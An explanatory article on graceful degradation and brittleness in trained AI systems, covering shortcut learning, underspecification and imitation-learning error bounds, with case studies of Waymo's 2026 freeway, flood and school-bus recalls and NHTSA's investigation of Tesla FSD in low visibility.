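# Graceful degradation and predictable failure in task-trained AI systems

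## What makes a failure abrupt, gradual, predictable or safe

In engineering, graceful degradation is a gradual loss of performance as conditions worsen, during which a system keeps some useful function. An office building that loses grid power and runs its lifts slowly off a generator is degrading gracefully. Brittleness is the opposite, a steep loss of performance after a small change in conditions. Engineers now apply both terms to task-trained AI systems, meaning systems whose training data and objective come from the task they will perform. Examples include a network that learns to sort photographs from sorted photographs and a robot arm that learns to stack cups from recordings of people stacking cups. Such a system can work well for months and then fail outright in a situation that most people would find only mildly odd, as several of Waymo's driverless cars did in 2026 when they drove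 into freeway lanes closed for construction.

A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions of training and the conditions of use. "Distribution" here means how often each kind of input turns up. The training data of a camera network from a sunny city may contain plenty of glare and no snow, so a snowy street is "out of distribution" for that network. Researchers can measure the size of some shifts and draw a severity curve, which plots success rate against the size of the shift. Laboratories have begun to publish such curves for robot arms. The shape of the curve shows whether a failure is gradual or abrupt, but not whether anyone could have foreseen it, whether the system detected it, or whether anybody got hurt.

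### Two systems with the same average

Take two invented systems that do the same job in five levels of fog.

| Fog level | System A succeeds | System B succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 2 | 90% | 95% |
| 3 | 80% | 95% |
| 4 | 65% | 88% |
| 5 | 45% | 2% |

A and B both average 75%, so a benchmark that reported only the average would rank them equally. But B is brittle, with a largest single drop of 86 points, compared with 20 points for A, which degrades gracefully.

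How steep a decline looks depends partly on the scale used to measure the disturbance. Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, covered part of each test photograph with a square and increased the square's side in equal steps. Accuracy fell slowly at first, then faster and faster. But the hidden area grows as the square of the side, so at least some of that acceleration comes from the choice of axis. Fog levels have the same problem. If level 5 is ten times as dense as level 4, B's plunge followed a large change in fog density, and "brittle" is a harsh word for it.

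Predictability of failure is how accurately someone can say beforehand when, where and how a system will fail. B is more predictable than A for anyone who can measure the fog. At level 5, B fails 98 times in 100, so a forecast of failure is almost always right, whereas A fails about half the time. A forecaster who gives an attempt its true success probability *p* has an expected squared error of *p*(1 − *p*). If the five levels are equally common and the forecaster knows only the 75% average, that error is about 0.19 for either system. With a fog reading, it falls to 0.15 for A and 0.05 for B.

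An operator can also act on the forecast. In driving, this usually means defining an operational design domain, the roads, weather and other conditions in which an automated vehicle is approved to drive itself. If the operator keeps both systems out of level 5 fog, B's average success rate over the remaining levels is about 93%, compared with 82.5% for A. B, the brittle system, is then the better choice, provided that the operator knows where the threshold is and can measure the fog in time to avoid crossing it.

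Those provisos matter a lot. Suppose the fog gauge shows 4 when the true level is 5. The operator of A expects 65% and gets 45%, while the operator of B expects 88% and gets 2%. A steep curve turns a small measurement error into a large forecast error, which is why the two properties are easy to confuse even though they are separate. The forecasts also depend on somebody having thought of fog, and even a perfect severity curve for fog gives no information about how a system will handle an overturned lorry.

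### Noticing the failure, and what happens next

People can predict a failure that the system does not detect as it happens. B's engineers, for example, may know its fog threshold exactly even though the vehicle has no fog sensor. A system can also detect a problem that no engineer foresaw, as when a vehicle raises an alarm because its camera images look unlike anything in the training data.

Gradual failure can be harder to notice. A's success rate falls from 95% to 65% without crossing any obvious line, so an operator who would have stopped B at once may leave A running for a long time. Whether A's gradual decline is also safer depends on how much harm each failure does and how many failures accumulate before someone intervenes.

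A system's fallback is what it does once it can no longer perform its task: it may stop, slow down, switch to another sensor or hand control to a person. Lohn argues that detecting an unfamiliar input is most useful where an acceptable fallback exists. An alarm is directly useful in a driver-assistance system because a human can take over. A car without a steering wheel cannot hand control to a sleeping passenger, so it must swerve, hold its course, brake or pull over. Whether stopping is safe depends on where it happens, since a manoeuvre that protects everyone in an empty car park can block an ambulance on a narrow street. The safety of a fallback therefore depends on the surroundings in a way that steepness, predictability and self-detection do not, and a system with a known threshold and a working alarm can still do harm by stopping.

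### Shortcuts

One reason training on a task can produce abrupt failures is that it rewards any rule that gets the right answers on the training data, including unintended rules. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) calls such a rule a shortcut if it scores well on the usual benchmarks but stops working when the test conditions get harder.

Geirhos and colleagues give a toy example in which a small network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network does very well on new pictures with the same layout, but when the shapes are moved, its accuracy drops to chance because it had learned locations and ignored shapes. At least three rules fit the training pictures, based on shape, location or the number of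 white pixels (the moons are smaller), so a test set with the same layout cannot show which one the network learned, however large it is. Geirhos and colleagues also cite real cases, including networks that recognise cows on grass but miss them on a beach, and a pneumonia detector that did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. The detector had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and to combine that with how common pneumonia was there.

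Shortcuts explain well why a failure surprises people, since the ordinary test cannot reveal it. It is less clear whether they also explain why a failure is steep. For a single picture the change is abrupt, because moving the cow to the beach flips the answer. Over a whole collection, accuracy falls linearly with the share of beach cows. An experiment in Galozy (2026), *On the Structural Non-Preservation of Epistemic Behaviour under Policy Transformation*, has the same structure. It uses a small grid world with two possible goals, where an agent can make a detour to learn which goal holds the reward. When the reward is behind the same goal 90% of the time, a policy (the rule that turns an agent's observations into actions) that skips the detour earns a high return. When Galozy reversed the odds to 10%, that policy degraded sharply, while a policy that made the detour stayed stable. The collapse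 looks sudden because the odds changed so much at once, and an agent that always walks to the same goal went from finding the reward there in 90% of episodes to 10%.

A second experiment by Galozy is more relevant to predicting failure. Agents first learned to use the clue with both cases equally likely, then continued training with one case making up 98% of episodes. Their return under these odds stayed stable, but the difference in their behaviour between the two clues shrank before their performance under reversed odds fell. An engineer tracking that difference would have had a warning that was not visible in the return. The tasks are deliberately tiny, so the experiment shows that such a warning can exist but not how often it does.

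### Many networks that fit the data equally well

Two networks trained the same way often have different defects, although shortcut learning suggests they should share them. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training conditions. Accidents of training then determine which of these predictors it returns.

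In a simple epidemic model, early case counts grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/*D*, where β is the transmission rate and *D* is how long a patient stays infectious. Early data determine only that difference, so countless pairs of β and *D* fit equally well, even though their forecasts of the epidemic's peak differ by orders of magnitude.

The same thing happens in image recognition, on a smaller scale. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a standard network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on clean photographs did not reliably predict its score on corrupted ones. Ten versions of a detector for diabetic eye disease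 also varied more on images from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test set. Two of these versions were nearly identical in how well their stated confidence matched actual outcomes on the four familiar cameras, but clearly different on the new one.

All 50 networks lost more than 50 points on pixelated images, so testing one would have roughly predicted the loss for the rest. The seed changed the loss by only a few points. That difference hardly matters for a photo album, but a hospital or vehicle fleet that retrains its network every month has to repeat its stress tests each time, because last month's results came from a different network.

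Broad pretraining, meaning training on wide-ranging data before the intended task, improved accuracy on altered images but did not reliably make that accuracy easier to predict. The study also tested 30 versions of a larger network that had first trained on a very big image collection. Average accuracy on pixelated images was 55.5%, and the spread between versions fell to 0.8 points. On images with altered contrast, accuracy rose from 9.1% to 46.2%, but the spread also grew, from 0.8 to 1.9 points. The network's larger size may account for some of the gain in accuracy.

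### Errors that feed on themselves

Shortcuts and underspecification apply to a system that answers one question at a time. A robot has a further problem because each action changes its next input. In imitation learning, where a policy learns to copy recorded demonstrations, a slightly misplaced grasp can lead to a view that appears in none of the recordings. The next action is then also more likely to be wrong.

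*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) bounds how much worse than an expert a policy trained to imitate it can perform. The task lasts *T* steps, each costing between 0 and 1, and *e* is the probability, averaged over the steps, that the policy chooses a different action from the expert's in the situations that the expert visits. The probability that the policy departs from the expert's actions at least once during the run is then at most *eT*. In the worst case, every remaining step after a departure costs 1, which adds at most *T*. The expected extra cost is therefore at most *eT*².

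With *e* = 0.001 and *T* = 100, that ceiling is 10. If each mistake cost 1 and made the next step no harder, the expected extra cost would be *eT*, or 0.1. A policy that copies its expert correctly 99.9% of the time might therefore have an expected extra cost of 0.1 or one a hundred times higher, and its error rate on the demonstrations isn't enough to tell which.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a bound of *uTe* on the extra penalty that a learned policy incurs, compared with the expert, over a task of *T* steps. The error rate *e* must be measured in the situations that the learned policy itself reaches, and *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total penalty if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, *u* is a small constant. If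 a single mistake can ruin the whole task, as when a robot drops a glass, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the bound is then *T*²*e*, no better than the bound for ordinary behavioral cloning.

The total error reaches the quadratic ceiling only in the extreme case where all the error falls on the first step, so that one run in ten goes wrong immediately and stays wrong for 100 steps. If the same error is spread evenly over the run, the worst case averages about 4.9 wrong steps per run. In both cases, roughly nine runs in ten go perfectly and one fails, which the average doesn't show. Long tasks also steepen the severity curve. If steps are independent and a change of lighting raises the error per step from 0.1% to 1%, the chance of at least one departure in 100 steps rises from about 10% to 63%.

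Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. Researchers run the learned policy, record the situations it reaches, ask the expert what to do in each, add the answers to the training data, retrain the policy and repeat the process. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) still describes DAgger as a standard method, but it requires expert time and covers only the situations that the policy reached.

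*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that the performance gap between an expert and a policy trained on recordings of it need not grow with the square of task length. The result assumes a deterministic expert, a single rule used at every step, a set of candidate rules that includes the expert's, and a training loss equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the policy gives to the expert's action. Under these conditions the gap grows only linearly with task length, and it does not grow at all if the total reward for the task has a fixed range. In experiments on a simulated walker and an Atari game, the gap did not grow as tasks got longer.

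The result is much worse for continuous actions, such as the movements of robot joints. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that the error of smooth, deterministic policies can grow exponentially with task length, even in a physical system where disturbances die out by themselves. This can happen because the demonstrations may fit two different versions of the physics, and the correction that stabilises one destabilises the other. In the paper's hardest test system, sending no commands at all eventually beat every learned policy.

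That is a worst case by construction, and the same paper reports ways around it: policies that commit to several actions at a time, policies that generate actions by refining random noise, and demonstrations that cover a wider range of situations. Researchers still dispute why committing to several actions helps. Making fewer decisions could explain it, but *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) reports that policies that make a new decision at every step, using a slightly old observation, do about as well across 90 simulated tasks.

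Practitioners still encounter seemingly random failures. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), an account of an entry in a household-robot competition, labels such behaviour "Confusion", which probably occurs after the robot has entered an out-of-distribution state. This cause is an inference, since the label records only what the robot did.

### Two opposite reputations

Neural networks were once well known for failing gracefully. Connectionists hoped to explain intellectual abilities using networks of simple units joined by weighted connections (*Connectionism*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). In the 1980s, they considered graceful degradation one of the approach's main attractions, and Bechtel's (2002) textbook, *Connectionism and the Mind*, covers it under its own heading.

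A memory model that James McClelland built in 1981 illustrates graceful degradation and its limits. It stored 27 members of two imaginary gangs, with one unit for each person linked to others for the person's age, schooling, occupation and so on. If a description of a gang member has one detail wrong, the unit for the right person still becomes the most active, as long as that person remains the best match. When the error makes the description fit someone else better, the network abruptly returns the wrong person, which is a reasonable point for it to fail.

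Connectionists made a similar claim about damage. *Parallel Distributed Processing*, a teaching text, says that interfering with a network's units or connections degrades its performance gracefully, because the network spreads its information over many units. Both claims concern noise in the input or damage to the network, so they don't cover inputs of a kind that training never included.

The later charge of brittleness concerns unusual inputs. In *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything*, Marcus traces it to experiments behind a 1998 article, in which three-layer networks generalised modestly but went systematically wrong far from their training examples. Marcus connects this with a car crash involving an overturned double trailer, which the car's training pictures may never have shown in that position. The essay also includes a forecast that the AI industry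 would collapse, which has not happened, but the observation about unusual inputs doesn't depend on it. Finding that networks go wrong far from their training examples doesn't establish how steeply performance falls as inputs become less like those examples.

In 2020, Lohn defined a brittle component as one that works very well within some bounds and breaks readily outside them, and argued that neural networks fit neither half of this definition. To measure how accuracy falls, Lohn applied ten kinds of degradation, including blur, noise, darkening and occlusion, at ten strengths each, to a thousand ImageNet photographs. Five standard networks of the time then classified the images without retraining. Under Gaussian blur, accuracy fell roughly in a straight line and levelled off well above chance. Some other declines were more sudden, and under darkening and brightening the shape differed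 from network to network. Lohn also cites published results for the speech recogniser Deep Speech 2, which got 5% of words wrong on clean recordings of read speech and 22% on real noisy ones, against 6% and 12% for human listeners.

Lohn's curves are decent evidence that performance declines gradually when blur, noise or occlusion removes information from a familiar scene. Connectionists had promised that networks would tolerate roughly this kind of damage. None of the ten degradations places a familiar object in an unusual setting or position, such as a cow on a beach or a trailer on its side. Lohn's curves and Marcus's complaint can both be right, because they concern different kinds of shift.

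The other half of Lohn's argument compares classifiers' error rates with safety standards, and it depends less on shift. The best ImageNet classifiers of 2020 had first-guess accuracy percentages in the upper 80s on photographs drawn from the same source as their training data. Safety standards for critical systems set tolerable failure rates per hour, and the least strict aviation level that Lohn lists allows about one failure in a thousand hours. A classifier that processes ten images a second handles 36,000 an hour, so if every wrong label counted as a failure, it would need an accuracy of 0.99999997 to meet that level. The least strict automotive level is a thousand times stricter than the aviation one.

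## Waymo's cars in closed freeway lanes and flooded roads

A failure rate per hour is an average, so it doesn't show whether failures are spread out or clustered. The failures behind Waymo's freeway recalls in 2026 were clustered. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs a taxi service with several thousand driverless cars. Its cars drove into freeway construction zones at least 13 times in April and May, and 12 of those entries happened on two days. More followed in October and November, after every car had received a software remedy.

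In a recall, Waymo reports a safety defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, and then changes the software, the maps or the conditions in which the cars may drive. Waymo owns all of these cars, so no customers have to take them to a garage.

### Thirteen entries in the spring

According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the first six entries into construction zones happened in Phoenix. One car on 11 April and five on 19 April failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on how the cars detect and respond to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking off a closed lane and into active roadworks. The next day, Waymo restricted freeway driving again until it could identify and address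 the root causes.

The Phoenix entries look easier to foresee than the Bay Area ones. Road crews had planned the Phoenix closures, so in principle Waymo could have added them to the cars' maps before any car set out. A map is less help at the edge of a closed lane, where the car has to work out from the cones which side is open.

There is little sign that the cars treated being in a construction zone as an emergency. Waymo says the defect was that a car might enter a construction zone and drive through it "at speed". *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a ride in May in which a car carrying a couple accelerated through a construction zone with police in pursuit. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the Bay Area cars, told reporters that it "started freaking out" as the lanes merged (The Washington Times, 2026). That may mean the car's planning was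 unstable before it chose the wrong lane, though a passenger can't see why a car hesitates.

On 8 June, Waymo decided to recall all 3,871 vehicles that could drive themselves on freeways. It began installing new software on 16 June, resumed freeway trips on 25 June and had the software on every driverless car by 29 June. The update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and made cars slow down whenever they detected that they might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations so that remote staff could do more to help a car that had strayed into a construction zone.

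### Two causes that look the same from outside

Waymo said the Bay Area entries happened because the cars failed to recognise the construction zone "and/or" wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards over staying out of it.

A gradual decline in perception can cause an abrupt change in behaviour. Suppose, as an invented example, that a car's planning software gives every possible path a penalty and takes the one with the lowest expected penalty. A lorry is merging into the car's lane, and staying there has a penalty of 12. The other option is the lane beyond the cones, which has a penalty of 20 if it is closed and zero if it is open. If the software puts the probability of a closure at 70%, the expected penalty for that lane is 14, and the car stays put. At 50% the expected penalty is 10, and the car moves into that lane. The choice flips at 60%, so a drop in the estimated probability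 from 65% to 55%, in poor light for instance, is enough to send the car past the cones.

If the penalty for a closed lane is lowered from 20 to 10, the car goes in even when it is certain that the lane is closed, because 10 is less than 12. Better recognition would not keep it out. In both versions, a bystander would see a car driving between cones.

Waymo's filing doesn't describe how its planner weighs such things, so the numbers are only an illustration. But they may help explain why the June remedy changed both recognition and ranking, and why engineers might hesitate to forbid closed lanes outright. When a lorry swerves across the road, an empty closed lane may be the safest place to go, and police sometimes direct traffic through a line of cones. The right ranking depends on the situation, so there are many situations in which a planner could get it wrong.

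### The entries that followed the remedy

Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November, and on 9 November three cars drove into lanes that crews had closed with cones. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports both counts from Waymo's second freeway recall, number 26E086. The 9 November entries came three days after Waymo had updated its software again to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", as Wilkins reports from the same recall notice.

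The June remedy was incomplete even for closures like the ones that prompted it. Cones marked the lanes that the seven cars entered in May, as well as the lanes on 9 November. If the autumn entries had all involved a new kind of closure, the remedy might still have fixed what it was meant to fix.

It may still have helped a good deal. Freeway trips had resumed on 25 June, and the counts in the second recall begin on 1 October, 14 weeks later. The size of the improvement depends on how many closures the cars passed correctly, which the counts don't include. Eight entries in 80 encounters would be a failure rate of 10%, and eight in 80,000 would be 0.01%. Without that number, nobody outside the company can draw a severity curve for roadworks, from tidy, well-lit closures to confusing ones. That curve would be needed to call the cars brittle in the strict sense.

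On 10 November a Waymo car tried to overtake police who were holding back freeway traffic with a rolling roadblock. It drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked that too, according to Rivers. A patrol car that slows down across several lanes resembles ordinary slow traffic in most respects, and overtaking slow traffic is usually fine. That week, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered construction zones. Waymo then stopped freeway trips across the country and filed the recall on 19 November. The recall covers 4,488 vehicles, and Waymo was still working on a final fix at the end of November.

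By then, anyone who had followed the spring recall could have predicted the type of place where a car would next fail, though not the specific closure it would enter. That was enough to act on. Taking the cars off freeways narrows their operational design domain enough to rule out such entries, but it also eliminates every freeway trip, including the great majority that presumably would have gone well.

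### Slowing down for floodwater

On 20 April, the day Waymo's safety committee began to review the Phoenix entries, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that it might be unable to cross, slowed down and drove on. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because, on faster roads, they might slow for such water without stopping, as it explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

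The car's perception worked at least well enough to change its speed, but slowing down was the wrong response. Slowing is a sensible partial response when danger rises smoothly with speed, as it does on gravel or in mist, but a car that enters deep floodwater slowly can still lose control. A plot of the car's speed against the water's depth might show a smooth decline that looks like graceful degradation, even though the car still drove into the flood.

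Lohn argues that an alarm is most useful where an acceptable fallback exists, but the alarm must also trigger that fallback. The car could presumably have stopped short of the water, but detecting the water didn't make it stop. Deciding when detection should trigger a stop is hard. The car had identified the water only as *potentially* impassable, and a car that stops on a 40 mph road for every large puddle risks being hit from behind. Stopped cars can also cause other problems, as Waymo's did during a blackout in San Francisco.

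On the day of the incident, Waymo applied a first remedy to all the affected vehicles, using weather controls and map changes to keep them away from faster roads at times and places with a raised risk of flooding. The remedy did not change how a car responds to water, so a car that meets a flood the forecast missed may behave just as the first one did. On 6 May Waymo was still developing a final remedy, and NHTSA, in its letter acknowledging the recall, required an amended report describing it.

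### School buses

An earlier software fix is a second test of whether patching known cases carries over to new ones. In the United States, drivers must generally stay stopped for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out. Claims Journal (2025) reported that NHTSA opened an inquiry into about 2,000 Waymo vehicles in October 2025, after a media report of a car that stopped beside such a bus but did not stay stopped. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo describes a similar defect, in which cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus would move off before the bus had switched off its lights or folded its arm.

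So the cars generally began the correct response but ended it too soon. The second recall that Waymo filed on 19 November 2026 involved a similar failure. A car was following a police officer's directions at an intersection when something temporarily obstructed the officer, and a collision followed, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). To catch either failure, a test has to run until it is safe to go, because checking only whether the car can detect the signal would miss the problem.

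Waymo told the regulator that it had finished the school-bus fix on 17 November 2025. The school district in Austin, Texas, recorded another violation on 1 December, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, is examining further incidents there on 12 and 14 January 2026. The Austin district had meanwhile asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school, and an NHTSA official wrote to ask whether the company had done so. Granting the request would have avoided encounters with school buses, much as Waymo later dealt with floods by avoiding them.

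NHTSA opened a new inquiry in November 2026, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified came after the fix, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post that summarises the regulator's filing. This could be true even if the fix reduced the rate of violations. If the cars had illegally passed ten buses a month for three months before the fix and five a month for eight school months after it, the fix would have halved the rate, but 40 of the 70 violations, or 57%, would have come afterwards. The real totals are confidential, so nobody outside Waymo and NHTSA can tell whether something like this happened.

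Bot Mutiny also quotes Waymo's reply that it has received no citations since March. This is some evidence of improvement, but citations depend on somebody recording the violation and issuing a ticket, and schools close for much of the summer.

School buses should have been easier to patch for than roadworks, because flashing red lights and a stop arm are fairly standard, whereas crews lay out every construction site a little differently. If the violations with school buses continued after the patch, that is a reason to expect less from a patch for closed lanes. The evidence from both cases supports the conclusion that each remedy left some failures of the kind it was meant to remove, but not the stronger claim that the remedies failed to generalise at all.

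### How the average can be good

Waymo's overall safety record is strong. According to the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*, Fortune, November 2026).

The recalls and the analysis conflict less than they appear to, because they count different things. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn entries into closed lanes, according to Claims Journal, so even a later edition of the analysis would count none of them as injury crashes. A car that drives past a road crew at speed and frightens them does not change the injury rate if nobody is hurt.

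The lack of collisions is only somewhat reassuring, because the 11 autumn entries are a small sample for estimating the danger of driving among people working on foot. If each entry had carried an independent 20% chance of a collision, there would still have been about a 9% chance of no collisions at all.

Even if Waymo's cars injured people in a rare condition, their average injury crash rate might hardly change. Suppose that over some distance human drivers would have 100 injury crashes and Waymo's cars would ordinarily have 18. Suppose also that 0.1% of the distance runs through an unusual condition in which Waymo's cars crash 50 times as often as people do. If people crash there at their usual rate, they would have 0.1 crashes in that condition and Waymo's cars would have 5. Waymo's total would rise to about 23, still 77% below the human figure. The public as a whole would still be much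 safer with Waymo's cars, but a road worker who spends every night in the unusual condition would be exposed to the higher crash rate.

Human drivers make mistakes at closures for a variety of reasons, such as tiredness or a glance at a phone. Waymo's cars share a driving system, so a layout that misleads one car is more likely to mislead the next. This probably helps to explain why five entries happened on one day in Phoenix and seven on one day in the Bay Area, although Waymo's filing doesn't give the exact locations. Even if the expected number of failures is low, the worst day can be much worse than it would be if the cars' mistakes were independent.

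Seven entries in a day do at least get attention faster than seven spread over a year. Waymo restricted freeway driving for its cars the day after the Bay Area entries, and no authority can similarly restrict all the human drivers who share a bad habit.

When Waymo withdraws its cars from freeways or from roads that may flood, its later averages exclude those miles. A comparison with human drivers is then fair only if the human figures come from similar roads, hours and weather. The 82% figure describes the cars in the conditions Waymo allowed and can't be applied to conditions it has since excluded.

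### What the recalls leave open about training

The recall filings don't establish that the closed lanes are a standard example of distribution shift, though they may be. Waymo left the field for the cause of the defect blank on NHTSA's form in both the June freeway report and the flood report. Its description of the defect gives two causes for the freeway entries, but they explain only what the cars did wrong, not how the software came to be that way.

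The filings don't disclose how many construction zones were in the training data, how much of the driving system is learned, or whether the ranking of hazards came from data or from a rule an engineer wrote. If the data contained very few coned-off lanes, distribution shift is a good explanation. If it contained many, the system may have learned a shortcut, such as following the vehicle ahead, that happened to work in most of them. If an engineer set the penalty for closed lanes too low, the error has little to do with training, and broader pretraining would not have corrected it.

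For the same reason, the case can't show whether a car pretrained through exploration, or on wider experience, would have stayed out of the closed lanes. Testing that would require running at least two versions of the driving system, differing only in their training, through the same closures and counting how many each handled correctly. Waymo could perhaps do this in simulation with recordings from its own fleet, but its recall reports contain no such comparison.

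## Detecting a system's own degradation: Tesla's cameras and robot failure monitors

In the flood recall, a Waymo car detected the water but kept driving. The US regulator's investigation of Tesla concerns an earlier step, whether a car can detect that its cameras no longer give it a usable view of the road. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, brakes and accelerates, but a driver must supervise it. The driver is therefore the fallback, and may need a warning to know when to take over.

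### Nine crashes in glare, fog and dust

NHTSA opened the investigation in October 2024 after four crashes in which a Tesla entered an area of poor visibility with FSD switched on. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2024) lists sun glare, fog and airborne dust among the conditions that reduced visibility. One of the cars struck and killed a pedestrian, and another crash caused a reported injury. By March 2026 the count had risen to nine crashes, still with one death and one injury. NHTSA then upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles. The agency will also examine six more recent incidents as part of the analysis.

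Teslas used to carry radar as well as cameras. Radar measures distance with radio waves, which are unaffected by sun glare and pass through fog and dust much better than light does. In mid-2021 Tesla began moving to cameras alone. It also developed a degradation detection system, software meant to recognise when conditions have impaired the cameras and warn the driver. Tesla sent this software to new and existing cars as an update.

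NHTSA is investigating that software. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that, in the crashes the agency had reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses also revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, and in each of these FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

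These findings concern particular crashes, and the claim that the detection system has a safety defect is still an allegation. As with Waymo's closed lanes, a count of failures alone doesn't give a failure rate. Tesla also told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes that occurred with FSD engaged, which NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting.

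NHTSA also has not concluded that removing the radar caused any of the crashes. In July 2026 it asked Tesla for all materials related to an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) describes as apparently relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. That name is suggestive, but the letter includes none of the document's text beyond the title.

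Tesla started work on an update to the detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it told the regulator about a fatal crash from the previous November. By Tesla's own analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. That effect could be anything from an earlier alert to no crash at all, and the analysis does not credit the update with changing the other six. NHTSA is also concerned about the updated version, and in March it did not yet know which cars had received the update.

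In April 2025 Tesla told investors that a new "direct photon-counting" capability eliminates the degradation that glare causes. Better processing of the camera signal could plausibly help with glare, which is too much light in part of the image. Thick dust is harder to correct for, because it blocks much of the light from the road ahead.

Tesla has argued to regulators and in court that it repeatedly tells drivers that the car can't drive itself and that they must be ready to intervene at all times, according to a report on a separate FSD inquiry by CJME, a Canadian radio station. By that argument, a late alert matters less because the driver should already be watching the road. But a driver who can see fog can't tell how much of the road the software can no longer detect. NHTSA writes that the drivers in the nine crashes may have been unaware that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they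 were responsible for intervening. The agency also asked Tesla to account for 15 public statements about the system, including a post by Elon Musk that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions".

The July letter contained 24 requests, with answers due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for eight of the requests to 23 September. As of early December, Tesla's answers do not appear to be public, and the investigation does not appear to have led to a recall.

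### How early an alert has to come

In one of its July requests, NHTSA asks Tesla for the length of each interval in a handover. The first interval begins when the fog or glare comes into view. The system then has to recognise it, decide whether to stay engaged, and alert the driver before FSD disengages. NHTSA also asks how the car uses its brakes and steering at or before disengagement.

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second (67 mph) towards a lorry that has stopped inside a dust cloud. After an alert, the driver needs 2.5 seconds to look up, understand the situation and press the brake, during which the car covers 75 metres. Braking at 6 metres per second squared takes another 75 metres. The alert must therefore come at least 150 metres before the lorry, or five seconds at the car's initial speed. If the dust comes into view when the car is eight seconds from the lorry, the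 system has three seconds to recognise it and sound the alert.

| Alert comes this long before the car would reach the lorry | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 0 (the car just stops in time) |
| 4.5 seconds | 30 mph |
| 4 seconds | 42 mph |
| 3 seconds | 60 mph |
| 2.5 seconds or less | 67 mph |

If the alert comes half a second too late, a safe stop becomes a 30 mph collision. An alert two seconds before impact helps this driver no more than no alert at all, but a test that only counted alerts would record it as a successful detection. These numbers are invented, and a driver who was already watching the road would need less time, but an alert "immediately before the crash" is late for any driver.

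The car can make the deadline easier to meet by slowing down as it sounds the alert. If it brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared, during the driver's 2.5 seconds, the total stopping distance falls from 150 metres to about 121, and the alert can come a second later. Slowing down also carries risks, which depend on the traffic behind. Sometimes visibility worsens too suddenly for a timely alert. A car that comes over a hill into low sun may lose its clear view at once, and if there is a queue of traffic two seconds ahead, no camera monitor can provide five seconds of warning. The car would need to be going more slowly already or have another sensor.

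In 2024 Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. A silent yellow message probably takes longer to notice, at least for a driver who is looking elsewhere, and each second of delay adds 30 metres to the distance in the example. NHTSA has asked Tesla why it made the change. It has also asked what Tesla did to reduce false detections of poor visibility and the needless braking they cause, and whether those changes made the system miss more real cases. Anyone who builds a failure monitor faces this trade-off between false alarms and late ones.

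### Computing a score

Tesla has not published how its detection system works. Robotics researchers have published many monitors for robot arms. Most of them compute a score that should rise when the robot is in trouble, and raise an alarm when the score crosses a threshold.

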